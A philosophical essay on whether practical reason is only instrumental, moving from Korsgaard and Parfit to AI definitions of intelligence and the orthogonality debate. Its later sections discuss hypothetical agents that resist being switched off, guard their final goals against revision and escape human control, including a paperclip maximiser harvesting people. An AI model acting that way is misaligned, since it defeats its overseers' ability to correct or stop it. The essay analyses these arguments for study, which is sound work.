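Immanuel Kant thought that the rule about means needed "no special discussion". Christine Korsgaard, who otherwise follows him closely, thinks it needs a lot of discussion. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she asks what makes the rule binding and argues that an instrumentalist can't explain this.

1. Practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends.
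2. A rule can guide a person only if she is able to break it.
3. If a person's end were simply whatever desire was moving her, she could never break this rule, because whenever she neglected the means she would no longer have the end.
4. So having an end must involve committing oneself to it, in a way that lasts when other desires pull in a different direction.
5. A person can commit herself in this way only to an end that she takes to be good and thinks she has reason to pursue.
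6. So nothing requires people to take the means to their ends unless there are also principles that direct them to certain ends.

The case of Simon, who set out to collect the levy and stayed for dinner, shows why Korsgaard needs the third and fourth steps. If his end is whatever moves him at the moment, then during the third dinner his end is dinner, and he is pursuing it successfully. We can say he is failing at something only if we say he is still committed to the levy while he eats. As Korsgaard writes, "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end".

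Some philosophers on Hume's side resist even this much. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay is sceptical that there is any such norm, and he argues that nobody can really intend an end without intending the means. He would have to say that the singer didn't really intend to live. That may be true of the singer, but it is harder to believe that everyone who puts off going to the dentist doesn't really intend to look after their teeth.

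The argument depends on its fifth step. Without it, Korsgaard has shown only that people commit themselves to ends and sometimes fail to follow through, which an instrumentalist can accept. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, attacks this step with a case of what he calls cleverness. He takes the word from translations of Aristotle but uses it more narrowly, for skill in pursuing an end that one thinks is bad. In the example, a man decides, against his better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, and finds the only shop in town that will sell him one. He doesn't endorse what he is doing. But once he has decided to get the rum, he would be muddled if he didn't try to find a shop, so the rule about means still seems to apply to him.

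Korsgaard could answer that the man must see something good about the rum, or he wouldn't go out for it. Wallace agrees that something has to attract him, but thinks finding an idea attractive is different from believing it. A teacher may be struck on the first warm day of term by how pleasant the beach would be, without accepting that this is a reason to miss her class. Wallace adds that angry or embittered people sometimes do things because they seem bad.

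The conclusion also doesn't follow from the fifth step. Victor meets the condition in that step because he takes power to be good, but he may be wrong, or there may be no truth about it. Korsgaard concludes that there must be principles about ends, not merely that people must believe in them. Wallace explains that she tries to supply the missing step elsewhere, by arguing that anyone who makes a choice accepts a general principle, which eventually commits him to the moral law. Wallace calls this approach "extremely ambitious". If the fifth step is true and the rest fails, instrumentalists still can't make plans without treating some ends as worth pursuing, which is awkward for them but wouldn't show that any end really is worth pursuing.

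Another of Korsgaard's arguments doesn't depend on the agent endorsing the end. She says that if I always let timidity, idleness or depression put me off, I never will any end. Different desires control me in turn, and I don't exist as an agent. This seems right about someone who never follows through, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with missing one dental appointment, since most people who miss one remain agents.

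### What kind of rule is it?

James Dreier also thinks that the means-end rule has a special status, but he draws the opposite moral. He starts from a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, and he could go on accepting such premises and refusing the conclusion forever.

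A woman might want to catch a train and know that she must leave at once, but not see why that should make her leave. Persuading her to adopt the further end of doing what means-end reasoning requires wouldn't help, because she would do nothing about that end either. Dreier concludes that nobody can respond to reasons without being disposed to take the means to their ends, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental.

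The train case suggests that this disposition is basic and doesn't depend on a prior judgement that the end is good. But Kolodny and Brunero point out that it doesn't show what people have reason to do. A person who couldn't draw inferences couldn't be persuaded by argument, but that doesn't mean every reason for a belief comes from an inference. I may have reason to believe that it is raining because I can see the rain. Similarly, people might need means-end reasoning to act on any reason, even if many of their reasons came from other sources, such as the needs of an ill friend.

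Broome offers a different way to hold on to the rule without saying that ends must be good. It depends on where the word "ought" goes. One could state the rule in either of these ways:

- *Narrow scope:* If you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you ought to intend that means.
- *Wide scope:* You ought to make the following true: if you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you intend that means.

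Suppose Victor intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to have a rival killed. The narrow rule implies that he ought to intend the murder. This can't be right, and Way makes the same point about any wicked or crazy means. The wide rule only forbids Victor to keep both the intention and the belief without intending the murder, so he can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power.

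If the wide rule is correct, Korsgaard's fifth step looks unnecessary. She needed the end to be worth pursuing because it seemed odd for reason to require someone to take the means to a worthless end. The wide rule never requires that. It can apply to the man who wants rum, to Victor, and to Kant's two examples, a doctor who wants to cure her patient and a poisoner who wants to kill his victim.

But the wide rule puts oddly few limits on how people comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to remove the conflict between a person's attitudes: intending the means, dropping the end, and abandoning the belief that connects them. Victor could therefore satisfy the rule through wishful thinking, by persuading himself, against all the evidence, that his rival is harmless.

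It also isn't clear how the wide rule applies to somebody who can't change his end. If Victor couldn't stop wanting to rule or give up his belief about the rival, he could comply only by intending the murder. The rule would then seem to require him to intend it, which is the result it was supposed to avoid. Michael Bratman, who thinks we should be coherent because we have reason to govern ourselves, might say that a man with an end he can't revise isn't governing himself, so this reason doesn't apply to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement replies that such a man might not know that his end is fixed. He might reflect carefully and decide to take the means, and that looks like self-government.

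Broome and Wallace disagree about why the wide rule binds anyone. Broome thinks that to intend something is to be set to make it true. If I am set to make it true that I reach my class by eleven, and I can do that only by leaving by half past ten, then I must also be set to make it true that I leave by then. Wallace objects that in autumn I also can't reach the class without crushing the acorns on the road, and nobody would call me irrational for not intending to crush them. Broome can reply that crushing them is a consequence of the journey and not a means to it, but then he has to explain the difference.

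Wallace traces the rule to beliefs instead. In his view, people can't intend something unless they believe it is possible, so the man who intends to get the rum must believe that he can. But if he also believes that he can get it only if he intends to go to the shop, and knows that he doesn't intend to go, his beliefs imply that he can't. His mistake is therefore partly a contradiction among his beliefs, which explains why the rule binds him without assuming that rum is valuable. Kolodny and Brunero doubt that intending something requires believing it is possible. Someone might intend to go shopping on Thursday without having considered whether the shops will be open.

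Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, who co-wrote that entry with one other person, doubt that there is a separate rule about means. Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality is a myth. He accepts that reasons for an end are usually reasons for steps that would help to achieve it, but doubts that people have an extra reason to be coherent. Failing to take the means shows that a person's capacities aren't working properly, much as misreading a road sign shows that her eyesight isn't. It doesn't follow that she has a reason to function properly every time. For example, if someone has an unshakeable intention to kill her boss, nothing is gained by her taking effective steps to carry it out.

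Kolodny suggests that the pressure to be coherent comes from what we already think we have reason to do. When I tell a friend that it is irrational to want to pass the exam and not study, I am pointing out that he himself thinks he ought to study. He may be wrong about that, so the rule of coherence only seems to have authority. A variation on the case of the boss is a problem for this account. Suppose the woman knows she ought to give up her plan, but instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She is now defying her own opinion about what she ought to do. Yet she seems to have corrected one fault, that of planning a murder and doing nothing about it.

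The doubts of Raz and Kolodny threaten instrumentalism more directly than Korsgaard's argument does. Korsgaard accepts the instrumentalist's rule about means and says there must be other rules too. If Raz and Kolodny are right, the rule that was supposed to be the whole of practical reason isn't a separate part of it. An instrumentalist could still claim that all reasons come from desires, but couldn't defend that claim by appealing to how obvious the rule about means seems.

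### How much can someone work out from what he already wants?

The instrumentalist's position is stronger if reasoning from desires includes more than looking for causes. Bernard Williams argued that it does in *Internal and External Reasons*, reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981). He thought that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from motives he already has could lead him to it. Such deliberation includes working out how to fit several desires into one day, deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more, and settling what would make for an entertaining evening. The last of these specifies an end, as Ruth did when she worked out how to be a good friend to Tom. Imagination also plays a part, since a man who pictures his plan in detail may find that he no longer wants it, or that he wants something new.

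*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, a paper on the recent decline of the idea, even lists Williams among philosophers who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. According to the paper, these philosophers class the discovery of means as theoretical reasoning. For example, that a levy would bring in 70,000 drachmas is a fact that even someone with no interest in the aqueduct could learn.

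On Williams's account, Clara's question to the baker was good practical reasoning, even if it drew only on his own motives. When she asked whether he would still be glad in ten years, he had to imagine those years, and he might have changed his mind. Daniel left this out. So an instrumentalist of Williams's kind could say that Daniel's reasoning was incomplete without saying that any final end is irrational. But this reply only applies to clients who have some motive Clara can appeal to. If the baker cared only about owning the bakery, imagining a lonely old age wouldn't move him, and Williams would have to say that he had no reason to stop.

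### A man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his own pain as most people do, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone. Offered a mildly painful operation on Wednesday or an agonising one on Tuesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will be terrible, that he will be the one who feels it, and that there is nothing special about Tuesdays.

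Nearly everyone at first thinks this man is irrational. Hume couldn't agree, since he said it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. A modern instrumentalist might point out that if the man wants to keep his money, he is bad at getting what he wants, because his preferences will cost him money. On Monday he would pay the hospital to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay again to move it back, so he would have paid two fees and still have the operation on Wednesday.

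This answer works only if the hospital allows changes at short notice. If it doesn't, the man pays once, wakes up on Tuesday in terror and has the agonising operation. His plan on Monday was flawless, judged by what he wanted then. The instrumentalist could reply that the man should also have considered what he would want on Tuesday. But that requires him to care about his later desires whether or not he cares about them now, which is a requirement of prudence and goes beyond finding means to his present ends.

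The instrumentalist can still say that the man is very odd but not irrational. They can add that our reaction is unreliable, because we have never met anyone like this and can't help imagining that he secretly minds. That may be true, but Parfit's description rules out any secret concern, and people who carefully imagine the case as described still tend to think that being indifferent to agony merely because of the name of the day is some kind of mistake. If they are right, at least one pattern of concern is irrational in itself, and instrumentalism is false as a fully general claim.

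That would support Aristotle only a little. The man distinguishes between two pains that he thinks are alike in every way that matters, and Victor does nothing like that. One could hold that ends mustn't depend on arbitrary distinctions and still find nothing irrational in wanting power.

A villain whose attitudes are coherent is a better test of whether wicked ends are irrational. Kolodny and Brunero describe a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Suppose he has also thought about the deaths, including his own, and has no other desire strong enough to hold him back. His attitudes are then fully coherent. If what people ought to do depends only on what would best satisfy their desires, he ought to press the button.

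An instrumentalist doesn't have to approve of the madman who wants to kill millions of people by pressing a button. She can say that he is as wicked as anyone could be, that everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, and that "irrational" is too weak a word for him. She may add that he "ought" to press the button only in the sense that it would get him what he wants, just as a toxicologist might say that a poisoner ought to use a larger dose. This is a good answer to the complaint that instrumentalism is too lenient towards wicked people, but it works less well if the madman asks for advice. If he sincerely wonders what he ought to do, he isn't asking which action best fits his desires, since he already knows that. "Don't press it" seems to be a true answer to his question, but an instrumentalist has to say that it expresses only what the rest of us want.

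People's reactions to the villain are also harder to interpret than their reactions to the man who ignores future Tuesdays. Almost everyone condemns the villain, but it is difficult to tell whether they are judging his reasoning or his character, and someone who already agrees with Hume will think they are judging only his character. The man who ignores future Tuesdays hurts only himself, so there is less moral disapproval to confuse with a judgement about his reasoning.

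### What follows for cleverness

Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the principle of taking the means to one's ends "cannot stand alone". If she is right, cleverness can't be the whole of practical reason, because the principle that clever people follow so well has no authority by itself. Victor is bound by his plans only because he thinks ruling the city is worth the trouble, and he can't use cleverness to decide whether it is. But her argument is about what people ought to do, not what they can do. Victor would be just as good at raising money if his ends were indefensible, and he could go on for years without asking whether they were.

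If she is wrong because Wallace is right, cleverness has its own standard, which the man looking for rum at midnight can meet or fall short of whatever he or anybody else thinks of his goal. This fits Aristotle's claim that a weak-willed person can be clever. It doesn't make instrumentalism true, because a rule can be independent of other rules without being the only one, and Wallace himself thinks the man is wrong to have this goal. The case for instrumentalism would still rest on the difficulty Helen had with Victor, of finding anything to say about a final end that didn't concern its effects or his other desires.

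## What do AI researchers mean by intelligence?

AI researchers wanted to build machines that solve problems, so they needed a description of problem-solving exact enough to program. Later they also needed a way to measure a machine's intelligence. The best-known descriptions and measures take the goal as given, and researchers have mostly not tried to settle whether practical reason includes more than finding means.

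### Driving a child to nursery school

In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (1959), Newell, Shaw and Simon described the General Problem Solver (GPS), one of the first programs meant to work on many kinds of problem. They had asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and they wanted the program to go through the same steps.

Its main method was means-ends analysis, which Newell and his colleagues illustrate with an everyday example. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and his car changes distance. But the car won't work without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the staff don't know he needs one. That is a problem of communication, which a telephone can solve.

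At each step the father compares his situation with his goal and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. If an obstacle blocks that action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, and he repeats the comparison for that subgoal. Once he reaches something he can do now, he can work back through the subgoals to the original goal. He phones the shop, the shop fits the battery, and he drives his son to school.

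GPS did this with logical formulas. In one example, it had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The first difference it found was that R was at the wrong end, so it applied a rule that swaps the two halves. The next difference was that one formula had "if" where the other had "or". The first rule it tried didn't fit the formula, and making it fit would have meant removing a difference as hard as the original, so GPS dropped that subgoal and tried another rule, which gave "P or Q". One more swap finished the proof. The programmers had supplied a table of which rules affect which differences, and had ranked the differences by difficulty.

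GPS also evaluates each goal before working on it, partly to see whether it is "worthwhile achieving". This test resembles Clara's question to the baker, but GPS cannot reject the problem it was set on the grounds that the answer isn't worth having. In the logic example, it rejects a goal only once, because that goal is no easier than the one it was supposed to help with.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that the program's name had caused "needless excitement", according to a Calvin University lab exercise on GPS. He suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. Newell and colleagues called the program "general" in the modest sense that they had separated its method from the subject matter. Once they had defined the expressions and operations of trigonometry for it, the same program could also try to prove trigonometric identities.

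### Did GPS implement Aristotle's algorithm?

Aristotle gives a similar chain of reasoning in *De Motu Animalium*, a short treatise on how animals move. Its central question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium*, is how thought and perception set a body in motion. Aristotle imagines someone who needs a covering. A cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a cloak. If making it requires something else first, and that requires something else again, he starts with the last thing in the chain. He might begin by shearing a sheep, just as the father begins by picking up the telephone.

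Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quote this passage in *Introduction*, the first chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook. They then quote the passage from Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* about the doctor who doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, and write that Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS) implemented "Aristotle's algorithm" 2300 years later. The same claim appears in the *Introduction* to the 2003 edition.

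The claim is right about the main idea, since both Aristotle's method and GPS start with a goal and repeatedly work out what it requires. However, Aristotle's doctor works back from health until she reaches something she can do today, while in the logic example GPS mostly works forwards, changing its current formula into one closer to the goal and setting a subgoal when a rule doesn't fit. Aristotle also says people look for the means by which the end is "easily and best produced", but GPS takes the first relevant rule it finds and tries another only if that one fails.

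A more important difference concerns the end itself. Russell and Norvig's quotation about the cloak stops just before Aristotle says that the premises of action are "of the good and of the possible". The tables that the programmers gave GPS correspond to premises about what is possible, but nothing in the program corresponds to a premise about what is good. Another of Aristotle's examples includes such a premise, when a man thinks that a house is a good thing and so builds one. The difference has limited significance, because the treatise is about what makes people and animals move, and a man who wrongly thought that a house was good would presumably still build it.

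Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that we deliberate about means, though scholars dispute how much that word covers. But in Book 6 he denies that a bad man who calculates correctly has deliberated well, and he says that nobody can have practical wisdom without good character. GPS implements neither requirement. At most it implements the part of cleverness that consists of finding the steps to a goal. This doesn't make Russell and Norvig's claim false, because they quote Aristotle to explain how knowledge leads to action and don't suggest that GPS was wise.

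Simon came to think that human reason, too, only serves goals. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called it a "gun for hire" that people can use for any goal, good or bad. This view is instrumentalism, and it recalls Gorgias's comparison of rhetoric to boxing. The metaphor is imperfect because a hired gunman can refuse a job that disgusts him. Daniel, who never questions a client's aim, would be a better example of what Simon meant.

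### Expected utility

GPS either reaches its goal or fails. Russell and Norvig point out in *Introduction* that this kind of analysis doesn't settle what to do when several actions would achieve the goal, or when none would achieve it completely. The father may have to choose between a risky way of getting his son to school on time and a safe way of getting him there late.

Decision theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, which represents how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

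Suppose arriving on time is worth 10 to the father, arriving late is worth 6, and missing school is worth 0. If he phones the repair shop, there is a 50% chance that they will arrive on time and a 50% chance that nobody will come and his son will miss school. The expected utility of phoning is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they walk, they will certainly be late, which is worth 6, so he should walk. But if the class is having its photograph taken first thing, he might value a late arrival at only 4, and then he should phone. The answer depends on how much he minds about the photograph, and he can't tell from the calculation whether he minds too much.

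In the 2003 *Introduction*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that acts, including a program, and a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. They add that people expect a computer agent to be "capable of taking on another's goals".

AI researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this standard. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of a rational agent. Perfect rationality would mean maximising expected utility with every action, which takes too much calculation to be realistic in most environments. Simon thought people "satisfice" instead, taking the first option that is good enough. For example, the father might choose the first garage he finds that can come before nine, rather than compare every garage in town. Another standard,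 bounded optimality, requires an agent to do as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. These standards differ over how thoroughly an agent must search for means, but under all of them someone else sets the utilities.

A machine could in principle change its utilities. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) cites the philosopher Olav Vassend, who observes that nothing in the formal theory forbids this, though the literature has almost completely neglected the possibility. But if the father wondered whether to care less about photographs, the instruction to maximise expected utility wouldn't help him until he had decided which utilities to use.

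### Legg and Hutter's measure

A program can choose very well within a single task and be useless at everything else. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but if the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue would need its programmers' help, while Kasparov would still be a formidable player. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use this example to show that intelligence has to be general. After reviewing definitions by psychologists, they propose that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

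To turn this into mathematics, they needed a way to tell an agent what its goal is. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude any agent that doesn't understand language. So they used a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action and whose total it tries to make as large as possible over time. People train dogs in a similar way. The dog always wants treats, but its trainer can make it fetch or sit by changing what earns them.

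In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and payout rules are the environment. The goal is part of the environment because the rules determine what earns a reward.

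Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after such a history.
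- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
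- **Σ** means that one adds up the results, and **Υ(π)**, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's final score.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a long formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter think that preferring 10 is part of being intelligent, so they wanted a measure on which agents with this preference do well on average. Deep Blue's score is very low because chess has a small weight, being a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other.

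The measure uses expected reward because luck can make a less intelligent agent more successful. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note only if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes. But the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, so a dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern may survive by saying no. Martha was lucky in the same way when the next port silted up.

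### An agent with a goal of its own

A sum over three environments shows how the formula works. Suppose their complexities are 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. One agent pursues whatever earns a reward. Another ignores the reward and has a fixed goal, to keep a certain lamp lit. In the first environment, keeping the lamp lit happens to be part of what earns a reward, but in the other two the lamp agent earns a little only by accident.

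| Complexity K | Weight | Reward-seeker's reward | Weighted | Lamp agent's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| **Total** | | | **0.60** | | **about 0.29** |

The lamp agent scores less than half as much as the reward-seeker, but it may be just as good at finding means. It might rewire the lamp when a cable fails, store spare bulbs and outwit anyone who tries to switch it off. These actions affect its score only if they also earn a reward. So the formula measures both an agent's readiness to serve whatever goal an environment sets and its skill in doing so. An agent can be very skilled at serving one fixed goal and still get a low score, because missing a reward has the same effect on the score whether the agent can't earn it or doesn't care about it.

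Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" even if it had no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence to affect the world. They set such cases aside because nobody could observe the intelligence and it would make no practical difference. That is reasonable for an agent that does nothing, but anyone who tried to turn the light off would easily see the lamp agent's ingenuity.

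They could answer that they set out to measure only agents with the fixed goal of maximising reward, and that the lamp agent isn't one. The formula then defines intelligence for machines that people can direct. Daniel would score well because he adopts each client's aim as soon as he hears it. Victor would score well only when a client's aim also helped him to rule the city. But Victor did raise the money for the aqueduct, so a good score in one environment doesn't show that an agent has the goal its testers intended.

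The weights don't depend on whether a goal is good, either. An environment that rewards an agent for poisoning guests counts as much as an equally complex one that rewards it for feeding them. Legg and Hutter don't restrict how an agent works internally, so one that reflected on its goals could take the test, but the reflection would raise its score only if it led to more reward. They derived their measure from a ranking topped by AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier. Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI cannot revise the reward it pursues.

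Nobody can calculate the K in the formula exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for everything. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by how well an agent decides across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

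The choice of weights can change which agent ranks as more intelligent. Suppose a third agent earns 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 in the three environments. Its unweighted average is 0.63, slightly higher than the reward-seeker's 0.60. But it does best in the most complex environment, which counts least, so its score on Legg and Hutter's formula is only 0.44.

### Getting what one wants, and learning quickly

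Stuart Russell's own definition, which Müller and Cannon quote from his 2019 book, is more favourable to the lamp agent. Roughly, an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. The lamp agent is intelligent on this definition because its goal is to keep the lamp lit and it is good at doing so. Victor is very intelligent on this definition too. Intelligence in this sense is closer to what Aristotle meant by cleverness.

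The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise defines intelligence as roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", and adds that a search for the best plans can serve any goal. He needs a definition of this kind for the orthogonality thesis, his claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He and Russell can both call the lamp agent intelligent and still find its goal of keeping a lamp lit forever ridiculous, because on their definitions a ridiculous goal doesn't make an agent less intelligent.

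François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to treating skill as intelligence. With enough practice or help from programmers, a system can become skilled at a task without being able to learn much else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account how much it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from those it had met before. If two cooks start with the same knowledge and learn to make equally good soufflés, one after three attempts and the other after three hundred, Chollet would call the first more intelligent at this kind of task because she learned more efficiently.

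Chollet's definition distinguishes learning from mere skill, but like the others, it doesn't assess ends. A forger who can copy any signature after seeing it twice acquires skills very efficiently. A colleague who learns more slowly because she keeps wondering whether they should be forging signatures gets no credit under this definition for her doubts.

Chollet also designed a set of puzzles to test this ability, and the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive environments. They come without instructions, so a system has to work out what counts as winning as well as how to win. GPS never had to work out the goal, because its users stated every problem for it. But a system that works out the goal of an environment has discovered what the designer chose, and the test doesn't require it to judge whether that goal is worth reaching. Daniel does something similar when he finds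 out exactly what a client wants.

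## Can a pure means-end optimiser count as intelligent?

By most AI researchers' definitions, a machine that only finds efficient means to a given goal could be extremely intelligent. Aristotle would call it clever at best. The choice of definition matters because a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity uses the word "intelligence" in both of its premises, and two philosophers think the meaning changes from one premise to the other.

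### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) compares intelligence and final goals to the perpendicular, or "orthogonal", axes of a graph. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi.

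Nick Bostrom's most famous example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If this machine were a superintelligence, meaning that it greatly outperformed humans in nearly every intellectual field, it would find ways to turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into paperclips. It would do this to people because their bodies contain material it could use, not because it hated them.

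Bostrom thinks this sounds absurd mainly because we expect other minds to resemble ours. Even an alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like making paperclips than one with human values.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, or that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

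One can accept the orthogonality thesis without being an instrumentalist. Hume's view that beliefs can't move us without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if believing that murder is wrong always gave an agent some motive not to kill, a stronger desire might override that motive. Bostrom also takes no side on whether Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational. That man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, because he could be very good at choosing means. Aristotle could accept something like the thesis, since he thought that a bad man could be as clever as a good one.

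A strange goal isn't dangerous by itself, so Bostrom adds the instrumental convergence thesis, that some things are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a machine whose goal was to count sand could count more if nobody switched it off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the two theses as separate premises in the case for catastrophic risk. It mentions the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that seeking power is one of them.

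### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. *Singularity claim:* People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and it would escape their control.
2. *Orthogonality thesis:* Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goals.
3. *Conclusion:* Superintelligent AI is an existential risk, which means that it could wipe out humanity.

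The singularity claim goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, until humans were far behind. Müller and Cannon call the human-like ability in this argument "general intelligence". They call the ability in the orthogonality thesis "instrumental intelligence", which means only finding ways to reach a given goal, without reflecting on the goal.

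They think each premise is true in the appropriate sense of "intelligence", but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises need different senses. The mistake would be like arguing that light things are easy to carry and this room is light, so this room is easy to carry.

Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would be true only of the instrumental part. Clara has all of Daniel's planning skill, which can serve any aim, but it doesn't follow that Clara herself would serve any aim.

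The singularity claim is stronger than necessary for the argument, since there is already a risk if humans *might* lose control. But weakening the claim doesn't answer the objection, because a machine would still need certain abilities to escape human control, and Müller and Cannon suspect that these include the ability to question its goals. They therefore try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument.

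### Why wouldn't a general intelligence change its goals?

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon point out that a person brought up with the goal of counting sand could reflect on it and give it up. A superintelligence should be better at such reflection than we are, so it isn't obvious why it would keep making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon consider four possible explanations. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on its goals but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

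In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) goes through the same four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any kind of thinking that humans can. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal, since a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he thinks it would hardly ever revise them.

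His reason is that judging one goal better than another requires a standard. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it will compare the two choices by how many paperclips each would produce. If keeping its goal would produce a trillion and switching would produce a thousand, it will keep its goal. Bostrom similarly argues that agents have a reason to protect their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later.

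Häggström allows for exceptions. He imagines a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, capturing the paperclip maximiser. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the captor's goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The captor can read the maximiser's source code, so it would detect any pretence. The maximiser gives in because doing so will result in more paperclips.

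The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, rather than maximising them. He acknowledges that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes part of the view he is defending, that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal.

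The fact that people revise their goals does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that a highly intelligent agent *could* have a bizarre goal and keep it. To refute him, Müller and Cannon would have to show that an agent that judged everything by how many paperclips it produced would also be worse at physics, politics or designing computers. They could argue that humans are our only examples of general intelligence, and that it would be odd for an agent to be able to reconsider everything except one goal. That is a reason to doubt Bostrom's claim, but such an agent may still be possible.

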